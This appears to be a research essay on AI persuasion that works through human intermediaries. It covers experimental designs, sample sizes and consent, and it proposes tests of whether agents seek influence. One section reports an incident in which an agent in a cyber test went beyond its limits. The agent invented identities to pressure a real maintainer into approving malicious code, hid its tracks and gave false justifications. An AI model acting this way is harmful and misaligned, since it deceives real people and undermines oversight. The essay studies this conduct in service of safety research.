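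The response rates are better evidence than the election result. A party can lose for many reasons, and AI-generated ads are mostly a cheaper way to make ordinary ads, so they show little about what a long conversation can do. A one-point effect, like the one in the field experiment, would also be too small to detect when polls in key races were off by roughly four points.

Tadepalli also mentions OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far such a campaign has spread. The scale is one of the few measures in use that takes some account of intermediaries, because an operation reaches the upper categories when the mainstream media or celebrities repeat its message. By that measure, these operations had not persuaded any influential intermediaries to repeat their messages.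 But they were crude attempts from 2024 or earlier, and a score for visible spread would not detect an adviser persuading someone in private.

Linch weighs the same conflict and concludes that AI systems in the real world are somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. This estimate is lower than the experiments suggest because Linch sees so few signs of AI persuasion outside them. But Linch also describes how researchers in Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView itself, where it changed minds more often than about 98% of users, well above its rank in OpenAI's internal test.

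The gap between the two ranks is hard to interpret because they measure different things. But the live accounts invented people with relevant experience, including a rape victim and a trauma counselor, which the internal test did not reward. Ordinary experiments exclude this kind of deception for good reasons, but they may therefore underestimate what a dishonest operator could achieve with borrowed credibility.

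Some researchers expect the modest effects to last. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still consume little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in both sets of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, describes the real-world impact as uncertain.

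*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues against judging AI persuasion by a single conversation. In its scenario, a future AI reaches people through many channels at once, and six other sources confirm a lie, all of which trace back to the same AI. A trusted colleague could easily be one of the six. No experiment with a single chatbot would detect this. However, the argument is about systems much more powerful and less supervised than today's, and it describes a possibility without providing evidence for it.

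### Could influence through people close the gap?

Direct tests leave out the audience an intermediary could reach, so they might miss much of AI's influence. They also guarantee attention that AI systems rarely get, so they might overstate how much AI can persuade people, whether directly or through an intermediary. The field experiment allows a comparison of the size of these two errors.

If each user of the covert chatbot talked to three people, and each of those people shifted half as much as the user, the total change per user would be 0.034 × (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.085 standard deviations. That is 2.5 times what the experiment measured, but less than a quarter of the effect of one open conversation on a single person. Each user would have to influence about 19 people this much to match that effect. Most people don't discuss basic income with 19 others, and anyone who barely changed their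 mind has little reason to bring it up.

For public opinion, then, leaving out people reached secondhand probably matters less than guaranteeing participants' attention. The debaters' small gain after coaching also suggests this. So does the lack of visible effects in elections, since vote counts include both people persuaded by a chatbot and people persuaded by someone who had talked to one. However, vote counts would reveal only a large effect.

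The argument about attention overlooks intermediaries. If most people ignore political messages, someone who wants to reach them needs a person they already listen to, as the two-step flow suggests. Every AI system that approaches the public directly has trouble getting attention, which is the main thing a well-placed intermediary can offer.

An AI system does not need to win the attention of people who already use it for their work. Velez and colleagues had to wait for a chance to mention basic income, but the analysts in the farming trial had to settle the questions on which the agent had a preference in order to finish. Shoppers in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* were likewise choosing a book while they talked to the model. Covert influence worked in both the farming trial and the shopping study. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is good evidence that a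 slanted remark in passing does little, but it did not test a slanted answer to a question that the user had to resolve before a meeting.

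## How to measure the effect on people the AI never spoke to

To measure a relayed effect, researchers can randomize the intermediaries and then survey their audiences. Suppose 400 cooperatives must each decide whether to close an advisory service. In half of them, chosen at random, the analyst discusses the question with an AI system that argues for closure. In the other half, the analyst talks to the same system about something unrelated. All 400 analysts then brief their boards as usual, and the researchers compare average opinions:

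- direct effect = opinion of analysts in the AI group − opinion of analysts in the control group
- relayed effect = opinion of boards briefed by the AI group − opinion of boards briefed by the control group
- pass-through = relayed effect / direct effect

If support for closure averages 60 out of 100 among analysts in the AI group and 40 among those in the control group, the direct effect is 20 points. If their boards average 47 and 42, the relayed effect is 5 points and pass-through is 5/20, or 0.25. Subtracting the control boards' average removes the influence the analysts would have had without the AI.

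Pass-through, the relayed effect divided by the direct effect, is unreliable when the direct effect is small. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the covert chatbot moved its users by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.069. If the users' friends had moved by exactly 0.01, pass-through would be 29% for a direct effect of 0.034 and 14% for one of 0.069, and it would grow without limit as the direct effect approached zero. A study with a direct effect this small should report the relayed effect alone.

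### Interference

Interference occurs in an experiment when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. The usual analysis assumes that this never happens, so each person's outcome depends only on which group they were in. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) reviews what researchers can do when that assumption fails.

Interference, where treated people influence the control group, can make an effect look smaller than it is. If an AI system moves its users by 10 points and those users then move the control group by 3, comparing the two groups gives an effect of 7. Persuasion researchers mostly avoid this problem by recruiting strangers scattered across a country. This protects the estimate of the direct effect, but it leaves out of the study anyone the participants might pass the message to.

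An experiment on relayed effects has to allow interference between intermediaries and their own audiences while preventing it between one intermediary's circle and another's.

### Recruiting people who know each other

Public health researchers already run trials like this. They recruit people and some of their contacts, then randomize only the people they recruited first. In *Design of egocentric network-based studies to estimate causal effects under interference*, Fang, Spiegelman and colleagues (2023) work out the statistics for such trials, using one on HIV prevention as their example. In that trial, researchers taught some people who inject drugs how to avoid infection and encouraged them to share what they learned with the people they injected drugs with or had sex with.

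In an AI version, the intermediaries should name their contacts before the coin flip. Otherwise, someone who has just had a striking conversation with a chatbot might list the friends most likely to enjoy hearing about it. The researchers should also survey the contacts at this point so they can later adjust for what each contact already thought.

The intermediaries' circles of listeners should not overlap. Suppose every listener knows one other intermediary in the trial besides the one who named them, and a coin flip assigns each intermediary to the AI group or the control group. Half of the control listeners then know someone in the AI group. If one such acquaintance is enough to produce the full effect, the trial will find only half of it. Weinstein and Nevo (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference*, provide a correction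 for trials in which researchers can estimate how many of these links they missed. Applying it to the HIV trial suggested that ignoring the overlap could make the effect on contacts look too small and the effect on the trained people too large. Recruiting only one intermediary per workplace or club would avoid much of the problem.

### From the conversation to the audience

The researchers then randomly assign the intermediaries to a treatment or control group and do nothing to the audience. The control group's conversation with the AI determines which effect the experiment measures. If they discuss an unrelated subject, the relayed effect includes the effect of drawing people's attention to the advisory service. If they get a balanced briefing on the service instead, the experiment isolates the effect of the AI's slant.

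Afterward, the intermediaries should be free to talk, write or say nothing. Many will probably say nothing, but the researchers must still count their audiences. Suppose 30% of the AI group bring up the subject and move their listeners by 10 points. The relayed effect, averaged over all the audiences, is then 3 points. Dropping the silent intermediaries would make the comparison unreliable, because the AI may have affected who chose to speak. To learn what happens once the subject comes up, researchers can schedule a discussion of it for both groups.

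The audience survey should use the same questions as the intermediaries' survey, but be sent separately and reach people before they learn what the study is about. It should not mention AI until the end, where it can include a question about whether respondents consulted an AI system on the matter themselves. Those who did are no longer strictly part of the audience, but excluding them could introduce bias, since an enthusiastic intermediary may have sent them to the chatbot. Reporting results with and without them would be safer.

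The researchers should record attribution by asking intermediaries where their ideas came from and asking listeners whether anyone mentioned an AI. They also need the logs of the AI conversations, because in the farming trial a survey without logs would have missed most of the agent's influence. Finally, the researchers should tell both groups what the study was about and correct anything false they heard.

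### Two further comparisons

The basic experiment cannot show whether it matters that the persuader was an AI. To test this, a third group of intermediaries should talk to a human persuader. This person should be a stranger who communicates by text, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so that the intermediary has no closer relationship with the human than with the AI.

A human persuader may move intermediaries less than the AI does but still have more influence on their audiences. Suppose the AI moves intermediaries by 14 points and their audiences by 2.8, while the human moves intermediaries by 8 points and their audiences by 3.2. Pass-through, the share of the effect on intermediaries that reaches their audiences, is then 20% for the AI and 40% for the human. Intermediaries might be more willing to repeat what a person told them, or they might remember the human's argument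 better because it was shorter. Having the human send messages written by the AI would help separate these explanations.

In another group, the AI should talk to the audience itself, because listeners may be harder to persuade than intermediaries, whoever speaks to them. The 25% pass-through in the example of the 400 cooperatives could therefore make the loss from retelling look larger than it was. If the AI could move similar directors by only 8 points when it talked to them, the analysts' 5 points were already 63% of the direct effect. If the analysts had moved the directors by more than 8 points, the directors' trust in them would have added more to the effect than the retelling lost.

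### How many people it takes

An experiment on relayed effects needs far more people than an ordinary persuasion test. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction. For an effect of d standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The single open conversation in the study of covert persuasion had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, which takes about 121 people per group to detect. If 20% of that effect passes through to listeners, the relayed effect is 0.072 standard deviations. Detecting an effect one-fifth as large takes 5² = 25 times as many people, or about 3,025 listeners per group.

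Listeners who share an intermediary also tend to resemble each other, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated people. With m listeners per intermediary and a correlation of ρ between their opinions, the required number of listeners grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten listeners and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so the experiment needs about 4,390 listeners per group, or 439 intermediaries.

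That correlation may be optimistic, since Fang, Spiegelman and colleagues report about 0.115 in the HIV trial. The table shows how the number of intermediaries changes with the correlation and pass-through, assuming ten listeners per intermediary.

| Pass-through | Relayed effect (standard deviations) | Intermediaries per group if correlation is 0.05 | Intermediaries per group if correlation is 0.115 |
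|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.036 | 1,755 | 2,462 |
| 20% | 0.072 | 439 | 616 |
| 60% | 0.216 | 49 | 68 |

In the bottom row, the direct effect becomes the harder one to detect, since it still takes 121 intermediaries per group.

Adding listeners to each circle helps less and less. At 20% pass-through and a correlation of 0.05 between listeners in the same circle, the experiment would still need about 151 intermediaries per group even with unlimited listeners. Using the initial survey is a better way to reduce the sample. If people's earlier opinions have a correlation of 0.8 with their later ones, adjusting for them removes 64% of the variation. That would reduce the number of listeners needed from 4,390 to about 1,580, as long as listeners in the same circle are no more alike in the remaining variation than they were before the adjustment.

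Researchers could also have the AI argue to one group of intermediaries that the service should close and to the other that it should stay open. If both arguments work equally well, the gap between the two audiences doubles, and about 110 intermediaries per group are enough. But this version can't show which argument spread further, and people may be much more willing to repeat one side than the other.

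Even the full experiment would measure pass-through only roughly. With 439 intermediaries per group and a true pass-through of 20%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 35%. That could show that the effect reached the audience, but not whether the intermediaries passed on a tenth of it or a third. Identifying which kinds of intermediaries pass on the most would require even more groups. *Identifying Key Influencers using an Egocentric Network-based Randomized Design* (2025) gives a method for calculating how many groups are needed.

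### Pass-through does not isolate belief

People may change what they say without changing their minds, as the British writers who approved AI-drafted paragraphs did. Yet the formula divides the audience's change of opinion by the intermediary's, which makes it look as if the intermediary's change of opinion caused the audience's. The ratio is also undefined when the direct effect is zero, even though the relayed effect can still be real.

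Changes in attitude may also be a poor guide to what people do next. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), attitudes changed more when people said they had learned more from the AI (a correlation of 0.85), but the correlation between learning and changes in behavior was −0.16, which chance could easily explain. Speaking up at a board meeting is an action, so the conversation that most changes an analyst's opinion may not be the one that gets the analyst to argue for the new opinion there.

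Randomizing the intermediaries cannot separate these routes, because the AI conversation sets off both. Aronow and colleagues explain that separating them requires the strong assumption that no hidden trait affects both the intermediary's new opinion and the listener's response. Friends' shared interest in politics would violate it. A partial solution is to add a group in which the AI supplies arguments to people who already agree with it completely. Their opinions can't move any closer to the AI's position, so any effect on their audiences would have to come from what they say and how often they say it.

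### Voting within households

The clearest precedent is a study of human canvassers, *Is Voting Contagious?* (Nickerson, 2008), which looked at homes with two registered voters in Denver and Minneapolis before the 2002 congressional primaries. Canvassers asked whoever opened the door either to vote or to recycle. Nickerson then checked whether each resident had voted, including the one who had not come to the door.

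The recycling group let Nickerson compare people who had opened the door with others who had also done so, and their housemates with each other. People who are home and willing to open the door may be more likely to vote anyway, and so may the people they live with. Comparing visited homes with unvisited ones would have mixed up those differences with the effect of the voting message.

According to Aronow and colleagues, the voting message raised turnout by 9.8 percentage points among people who heard it and by about 6 points among their housemates, so about 60% of the effect passed to housemates. A large relayed effect can be detected with fewer people. R Documentation's *Voting Contagion Experiment Data* describes a file from the study with 7,722 rows, compared with 8,780 listeners in the two groups of the AI example.

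Voting is a favorable case for influence to spread between housemates, who see each other daily, can walk to the polling place together and mostly agree that voting is good. Opinions can also spread within a home. Aronow and colleagues describe a later analysis of a canvassing experiment that aimed to reduce prejudice against transgender people, in which the effect reached residents who had not come to the door.

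Imai and Jiang reanalyzed Nickerson's data to test whether the housemates voted because the first person had decided to vote or for some other reason, such as a conversation about the canvasser. They estimated that the first person's intention could explain most of the effect. This estimate depends on the assumption about hidden traits, so they tested how wrong that assumption could be before their conclusion changed.

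### Voting on Facebook

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) tested a much weaker message on a much larger population. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. Another 611,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder.

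The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. The reminder with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the one without pictures had no measurable effect. A person's likelihood of voting rose by 0.224 percentage points for each close friend who received the version with pictures. Ordinary Facebook friends had no detectable effect on turnout.

The effect on each close friend was therefore about 57% of the direct effect, similar to Nickerson's figure. But the average user had about ten close friends, so the total effect on friends was larger than the direct effect. Bond and colleagues estimate that the reminder brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

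These figures call for caution because about 98% of users received the reminder with pictures, so most of the friends had seen it too and were not strictly an audience. Facebook also posted news of friends' voting in people's feeds, so part of the effect may have come from the website rather than from what friends told each other. Aronow and colleagues add that the analysis of friends did not properly account for the reminder's direct effects.

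Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election with a better analysis. They also randomized the banner at the top of the page separately from the posts about friends. Together, the two raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points. Assigning the banner to a person's close friends raised that person's turnout by about 0.10 points per friend, while assigning the posts to a friend had no clear effect on that person.

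The estimated pass-through is about 42% per close friend, but the direct effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.03 to 0.44 points. Even if the effect on friends were known exactly, pass-through could be as low as 23% or more than 300%. The range is this wide, despite a sample of 15 million people, because calculating pass-through means dividing by the direct effect, which is small.

### Randomizing in two stages

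Some groups are too close-knit to divide into separate circles. In an office where everyone talks to everyone, each person who doesn't use the AI may hear from several colleagues who do. Researchers can handle this by randomizing twice. They first randomly assign each office a share of people who will talk to the AI, such as none, a quarter or three-quarters, and then randomly choose those people. The relayed effect is the difference between unchosen people in offices with AI users and people in offices without any.

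Suppose opinion averages 40 in offices without AI users. In offices where half the staff talk to the AI, it averages 52 among those who do and 44 among those who don't. Comparing colleagues within the same office gives a difference of 8 points and misses the 4-point effect relayed to those who don't talk to the AI. The 12-point gap between AI users and people in offices without them may also include relayed effects, because the users may have persuaded each other.

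A cash experiment in Kenya shows how misleading a comparison within a group can be. Researchers gave about $400 to half the households in randomly chosen villages. Three years later, recipients consumed $235 a month, $18 more than the $217 consumed by households in villages where nobody received money. Their neighbors who had received nothing consumed $188, which was $29 less than households in those other villages. Comparing recipients only with their neighbors would therefore have put the gain at $47. Colleagues of AI users could likewise react against what they hear, and a study could detect this only by including offices where nobody uses the AI.

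Varying the share of an office that uses the AI can also show whether people need to hear an opinion from several colleagues before they adopt it. If they do, the relayed effect might be close to zero when a quarter of the office uses the AI and large when three-quarters do. In a Chicago election experiment with about 70,000 people, researchers varied whether all, half, one or none of the households in a neighborhood received mail urging them to vote. They found some evidence that the effect spread within households but none that it spread between them.

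The design assumes that offices don't influence each other. It also needs many offices, and it measures the effect of working in an office with a given number of AI users, not the effect of a single intermediary.

### Traces outside experiments

AI systems already have many users, so researchers may be able to find traces of their influence on people who don't use them without running an experiment. Word choice is the easiest trace to count. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared more than 30,000 machine learning papers with 1,000 conference talks and found that words typical of AI writing, such as "significant," had become more common in both. But the speakers may have read from AI-written scripts.

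Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched unscripted speech for words that ChatGPT favors. Their data now cover 737,083 hours of podcast conversation. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining data on other words that had followed a similar earlier trend.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common, though the evidence was strong for only 13. The same words showed no such rise when the researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date, so ChatGPT is a likely cause of the change.

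We cannot tell from the podcasts how each speaker picked up the words. A host who says "delve" may have learned it from ChatGPT or from a guest who uses ChatGPT, and only the second case is a relayed effect. The only evidence Yakura and colleagues give that the words spread to people who never used ChatGPT comes from a simulation. A change in vocabulary also doesn't imply a change of opinion.

A trace can also disappear while the influence continues. Use of "delve" later fell below its expected level, as people came to associate the word with AI and OpenAI's newer models used it less, but this drop doesn't show that ChatGPT had stopped influencing people.

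Shared arguments are more informative than shared words, because an argument can change a decision. Most of the analysts in the farming trial repeated at least one of the agent's arguments. Outside an experiment, however, two people may have taken the same argument from the same newspaper, or the AI may have learned it from people like them.

Researchers can measure the effect on people the AI never spoke to by randomizing which argument the AI makes. Yakura and colleagues randomized words instead, in an experiment where 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot called an object by one of two names, such as "mug" or "cup," chosen at random. When people later described new pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed the pattern.

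Researchers could also test whether an AI's arguments reach people it never spoke to. The AI might defend a proposed tram line to some residents because it is quiet and to others because it frees up parking. Researchers could then ask the residents' friends for the best reason to build it. If 10% of friends mention parking when the AI used that argument and 2% when it didn't, about 134 friends per group would be enough to detect the difference, though more would be needed if some are friends of the same resident. The difference would show that the argument reached the friends, but not that it convinced anyone.

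For planned campaigns, investigators use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an expert on online influence operations, introduced in 2020. Its six categories are:

1. The campaign stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond the communities where it started.
3. It spreads among communities on several platforms.
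4. Mainstream media repeat its claims.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify them.
6. It provokes a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence.

Investigators can apply the scale quickly, while a campaign is still running. But it measures how far a claim spreads, not whether it persuades people. A celebrity may repeat a claim to fans who already believe it, and a newspaper might have run the same story without the campaign. The scale also doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot whose habits influence its users, because there is no campaign to rate.

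### Consent and harm

Measuring a relayed effect means studying people who may not know they are in an experiment. National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* describes the Facebook users in 2010 as unwitting participants. Few people would object to a reminder to vote, but this one may have brought 340,000 more people to the polls. Bond and colleagues note that 537 votes decided Florida in the 2000 presidential election.

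Participants in the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion consented, and the researchers told them that they might encounter persuasive information, but their friends had no such warning. The same is true of almost every persuasion experiment, since participants can always repeat what they heard to people who never consented. Surveying those people does not create that risk, and it at least gives researchers a way to contact them.

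Asking listeners for consent may change the result, because those who know that an AI has tried to persuade their friend will probably question the friend more closely. A reasonable compromise is to tell them beforehand that the study concerns how opinions change in conversation and that some participants may receive persuasive material, and to give them the details afterward. They should then be able to withdraw their data. Researchers also need the listeners' permission before recording private conversations.

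Correcting false claims is harder than in an ordinary experiment. The researchers can't debrief the intermediaries before surveying the audience, because the intermediaries might tell their friends. Any false claim therefore has days or weeks to spread, possibly to people outside the study whom no correction will reach.

The experiment is safer if the AI makes only true claims, on a subject where changing people's minds does little harm. Having the AI argue one side to half of the intermediaries and the other side to the rest would also help, because the shifts in opinion would roughly cancel out.

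An analyst who unknowingly repeats a slanted argument to real directors could also lose their trust when the study ends, even if everyone had agreed to take part. Researchers could avoid this by asking real boards to decide a fictional case. The analyst and the directors would still know each other, but no farm would lose its advisory service.

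## Whether AI systems choose to work through people

In the AI experiments described so far, the AI did not choose whom it talked to. The agent in the farming trial argued with the analysts because they were using it, and it would have argued just as hard with an intern unknown to the directors.

An AI system chooses to work through people only if it approaches someone because others trust that person. This depends on what the system would have done if others had trusted someone else. Suppose an agent argued with an analyst whom the directors trusted. If it would have argued with the analyst even if the directors had trusted the accountant instead, it was influencing whoever was present.

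### Ability and tendency

A system may be able to use intermediaries without tending to do so. It has the ability if it can pick a good intermediary when asked. To test this, researchers could give a model a company's emails, ask whom to convince first to get a proposal approved, and compare its answer with what the staff say. A system has the tendency if it uses intermediaries without being asked, while working on something else.

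Whether a model can identify the best intermediary and whether it would choose to use one need separate tests, because asking it to name the best intermediary already suggests the strategy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considers it much harder to find out whether models will misbehave when they have the opportunity than to find out what they can do. A high score for ability wouldn't be very alarming, since a useful office assistant should know whose opinion matters in a budget decision. A low score would be more reassuring, as long as the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

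### The July 2026 incident

Perhaps the clearest public case of an AI agent putting social pressure on someone without being asked to comes from a security test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding protected data on a simulated network. The models had internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

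In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the model believed a machine on the test network downloaded software from the project. Although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, it looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new name.

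This was fabricated support. The agent used invented people to approach the decision-maker, the maintainer, directly. Using an intermediary would have meant convincing a real person, such as a longtime contributor, that the code was safe and letting that person vouch for it. The agent did contact other real people, but to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code, not to have them speak to the maintainer.

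Still, inventing supporters only makes sense if the maintainer gives weight to other people's opinions. An agent that invents supporters unasked may be close to recruiting real ones, though it might never do so, since real people can refuse or report it.

The incident doesn't show how common such behavior is. AISI notes that it saw few events, under unusual conditions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but in others it broke the rules even with correct instructions. Later tests gave mixed results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model also created fake identities, and that it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. But Constantin reports that in replays of the July incident, newer models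 began the same attack far less often than Mythos 5.

### People who spoke up for an AI system

In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He published conversations with it and said he had put it in touch with a lawyer. Google rejected the claim and fired him the following month.

Lemoine was an intermediary, but LaMDA did not pick him. Google had given him the job of testing it, and some of his questions invited the answers he got. A model trained to continue conversations plausibly will often go along with the assumption in a question. If LaMDA would have given the same answers to any tester who asked, one tester who believed them was enough to produce a public advocate. It would be evidence of selection if, for example, LaMDA had asked for help only from people who could reach the press.

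Far more users campaigned for GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users who had grown attached to the old model protested, and within days the company brought it back for paying customers. A model with so many users doesn't have to select anyone to campaign for it. If it has 100 million users and one in 10,000 is fond enough of it to campaign, it has 10,000 campaigners. The GPT-4o users also had their own reason to campaign, because they wanted to keep using the model.

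Training that rewards answers people like can make users attached to a model such as GPT-4o without the model planning it. Before suspecting a plan, we would want evidence that GPT-4o encouraged protest, and did so more with journalists or OpenAI employees than with other users.

The effect can be harmful even if no system intends it. OpenAI changed its decision. A model whose users defend it may stay in service longer than a better one whose users don't care, and over several generations of models, companies could end up favoring systems that win defenders.

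### A test in a simulated organization

Researchers could look for the tendency by giving an AI agent a legitimate goal and a free choice of whom to contact. Suppose the farming cooperative asks an agent to get approval for a reasonable purchase, a new grain dryer. Helen, the operations manager, will decide. The agent can read the cooperative's emails and write to Helen or any of four colleagues: Amir, Beth, Carl and Dina. Its instructions don't mention persuasion, and all five people are simulated.

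The researchers would then:

1. Choose at random which colleague Helen trusts, and show this through old emails in which she takes that person's advice.
2. Choose separately, also at random, which colleague knows about dryers and which one has to sign the purchase form.
3. Let the agent work, and record whom it writes to first and what it says.
4. Repeat this many times, with other organizations and other goals.

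If trust makes no difference, the agent should contact the trusted colleague first in 25% of the runs that start with a colleague. This holds even if the agent has an irrelevant habit, such as always writing to the first person on the staff list, because that person will be the trusted one only a quarter of the time. A rate reliably above 25% means the agent's choice depends on trust. About 160 runs that start with a colleague would give an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 35%. Spreading them over many invented organizations would be better than using one, since a single story may contain an accidental hint.

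The emails should show who trusts whom, and the staff list should not state it. A line such as "Helen listens to Beth" would practically tell the agent what to do, so the exercise would go back to testing whether the agent can work through people rather than whether it chooses to.

### Telling influence from good practice

An agent that writes to Beth first may be doing what a good employee would do. Helen probably trusts Beth because Beth has sound judgment, so Beth may be the best person to catch a mistake in the proposal. Beth may also know what Helen worries about, such as fuel costs. The researchers therefore need versions of the task in which an agent seeking advice would choose differently from one seeking influence.

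| Change to the task | If the agent is seeking advice | If the agent is seeking influence |
|---|---|---|
| Helen trusts an old friend who knows nothing about dryers | It writes to the dryer expert | It writes to the friend |
| The trusted colleague can't speak to Helen before she decides | It still writes to that colleague | It writes to someone else |
| The agent has to find the best dryer, not get one approved | It contacts much the same people | Helen's trust no longer affects its choice |

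The second change, in which the trusted colleague is about to go on leave, is probably the most useful, because the colleague can still answer questions about dryers and about Helen but can't recommend anything to her. If the share of runs that start with the trusted colleague falls from 55% to 30%, most of the original preference was for that colleague's influence.

In the messages, the researchers could also count how often the agent asks Beth, the trusted colleague, questions and how often it argues for the dryer. They could check whether it asks her to raise the matter with Helen and whether it gives both of them the same facts. They should also record whom the agent wants credited with the idea. Asking Beth to "mention this to Helen, and say it came from me" is ordinary office politics, but asking her to present the idea as her own is much harder to defend.

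The agent's own account of its reasons deserves less weight. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident in simulations. They found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An agent might likewise write that it is consulting Beth for her expertise, then contact her just as often when she has none.

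Even a clear preference for influence would not prove misconduct. People routinely win over a respected colleague before a meeting, and many managers expect it. The researchers should therefore give the same task to human office workers. If 50% of them start with the trusted colleague, an agent that does so 55% of the time is behaving much as people do. The researchers could also add a version in which Helen asks to hear the proposal directly, without anyone lobbying her staff. An agent that goes to Beth anyway has broken a rule, which is more worrying than lobbying when no rule forbids it.

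### When the people are AI agents

Other researchers have simulated both the persuader and everyone it tries to persuade. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) put AI agents into five networks copied from Twitter, with 18 to 42 members each. For ten rounds, the agents posted, commented and shared while one of them argued for a policy. In half of the 4,400 runs, a second agent argued against the policy.

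In the runs with a single persuader, the researchers always gave that role to the member with the most followers, so the experiment can't show whether an AI would seek out such a position or how much the position helped. The results did vary with the shape of the network. In the most densely connected network, 22 to 52% of the agents moved toward a lone persuader, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 83% in the other networks. When there was an opponent, the pattern reversed, and agents moved toward the first persuader more in the dense network than in the others. But the researchers had set each agent's starting opinion by its place in the network, which may explain part of these differences.

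The researchers logged whether each agent had seen a persuader's message directly or through another agent. With two persuaders, direct exposure over ten rounds was associated with a shift of about 16 to 32 points on a 100-point scale. Relayed messages were associated with smaller shifts, and only those from the second persuader had a reliable association in all four models, at roughly 1.5 to 5.3 points. Some of that gap reflects how often the agents saw each kind of message. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, one relayed message from the second persuader was associated with about as large a shift as one direct message. With only one persuader, the associations were close to zero and inconsistent for both routes. The researchers did not randomize who saw which messages, so these associations may not be causal.

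In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested chains in which model A persuades model B, and B then tries to persuade model C. A argued for wrong answers to factual multiple-choice questions that C had initially answered correctly. In one chain, A changed C's answer 54.2% of the time when it argued directly and 19.6% of the time when it went through B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that B, a weaker model, could not reconstruct the argument. This drop is good news for anyone worried about misinformation.

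On matters of opinion, going through an intermediary sometimes worked slightly better. In the example Zhao and colleagues give, the success rate rose from 63.9% to 65.5%. They think B may have rewritten the argument in a style that suited C. But a 1.6-point gap on 1,000 claims could easily be due to chance, especially in an example picked from many chains. The loss on factual questions is much better supported than the gain on opinions. The researchers also fixed the order of each chain, so no model chose to go through another.

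### How well models imitate people

These results apply directly to offices where AI agents brief each other. They apply to people only if the models' stated opinions shift as people's opinions do, and ordinary language models don't reproduce those shifts well.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated people with real ones during conversations with a persuasive AI. In one check, the persuader only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false," followed by the claim. Plain language models simulating people moved further in response to this repetition than to real arguments from GPT-5. In one case, repetition moved the simulated person by 89 points out of 100, while the arguments moved it by less than one.

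The choice of simulated person also changed which persuader looked best. The repetitive persuader ranked first or second out of six against plain models, ahead of several leading AI systems, but came last against a simulation that explicitly tracked its beliefs and updated them by rule. This simulation also seemed more human, scoring 81 out of 100 compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for plain models, but the judge was another AI. Moore and colleagues found small differences in how closely each simulation predicted individual people's beliefs.

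A weakness for repetition matters a great deal in a network, where the same claim keeps coming around. Zhao and colleagues also found this weakness: when they replaced a persuader's visible reasoning with a single conclusion repeated to the same length, its success rate rose from 65.8% to 70.9%. Even random text in place of the reasoning achieved 61.6%, compared with 46.3% for no reasoning. An intermediary that only adds more text could therefore look effective among AI agents but bore people.

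Starting opinions are another problem. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had 391 people in Britain read Reddit comments on three topics and then asked six models to imitate each person. Given people's real starting opinions, five of the models showed no consistent lean in their predictions. When the models had to invent the starting opinions, all six failed. The models also changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Pohl and colleagues warn that even realistic starting opinions may become unrealistic over many rounds of simulation. The network experiment ran for ten rounds and began with opinions set by a formula.

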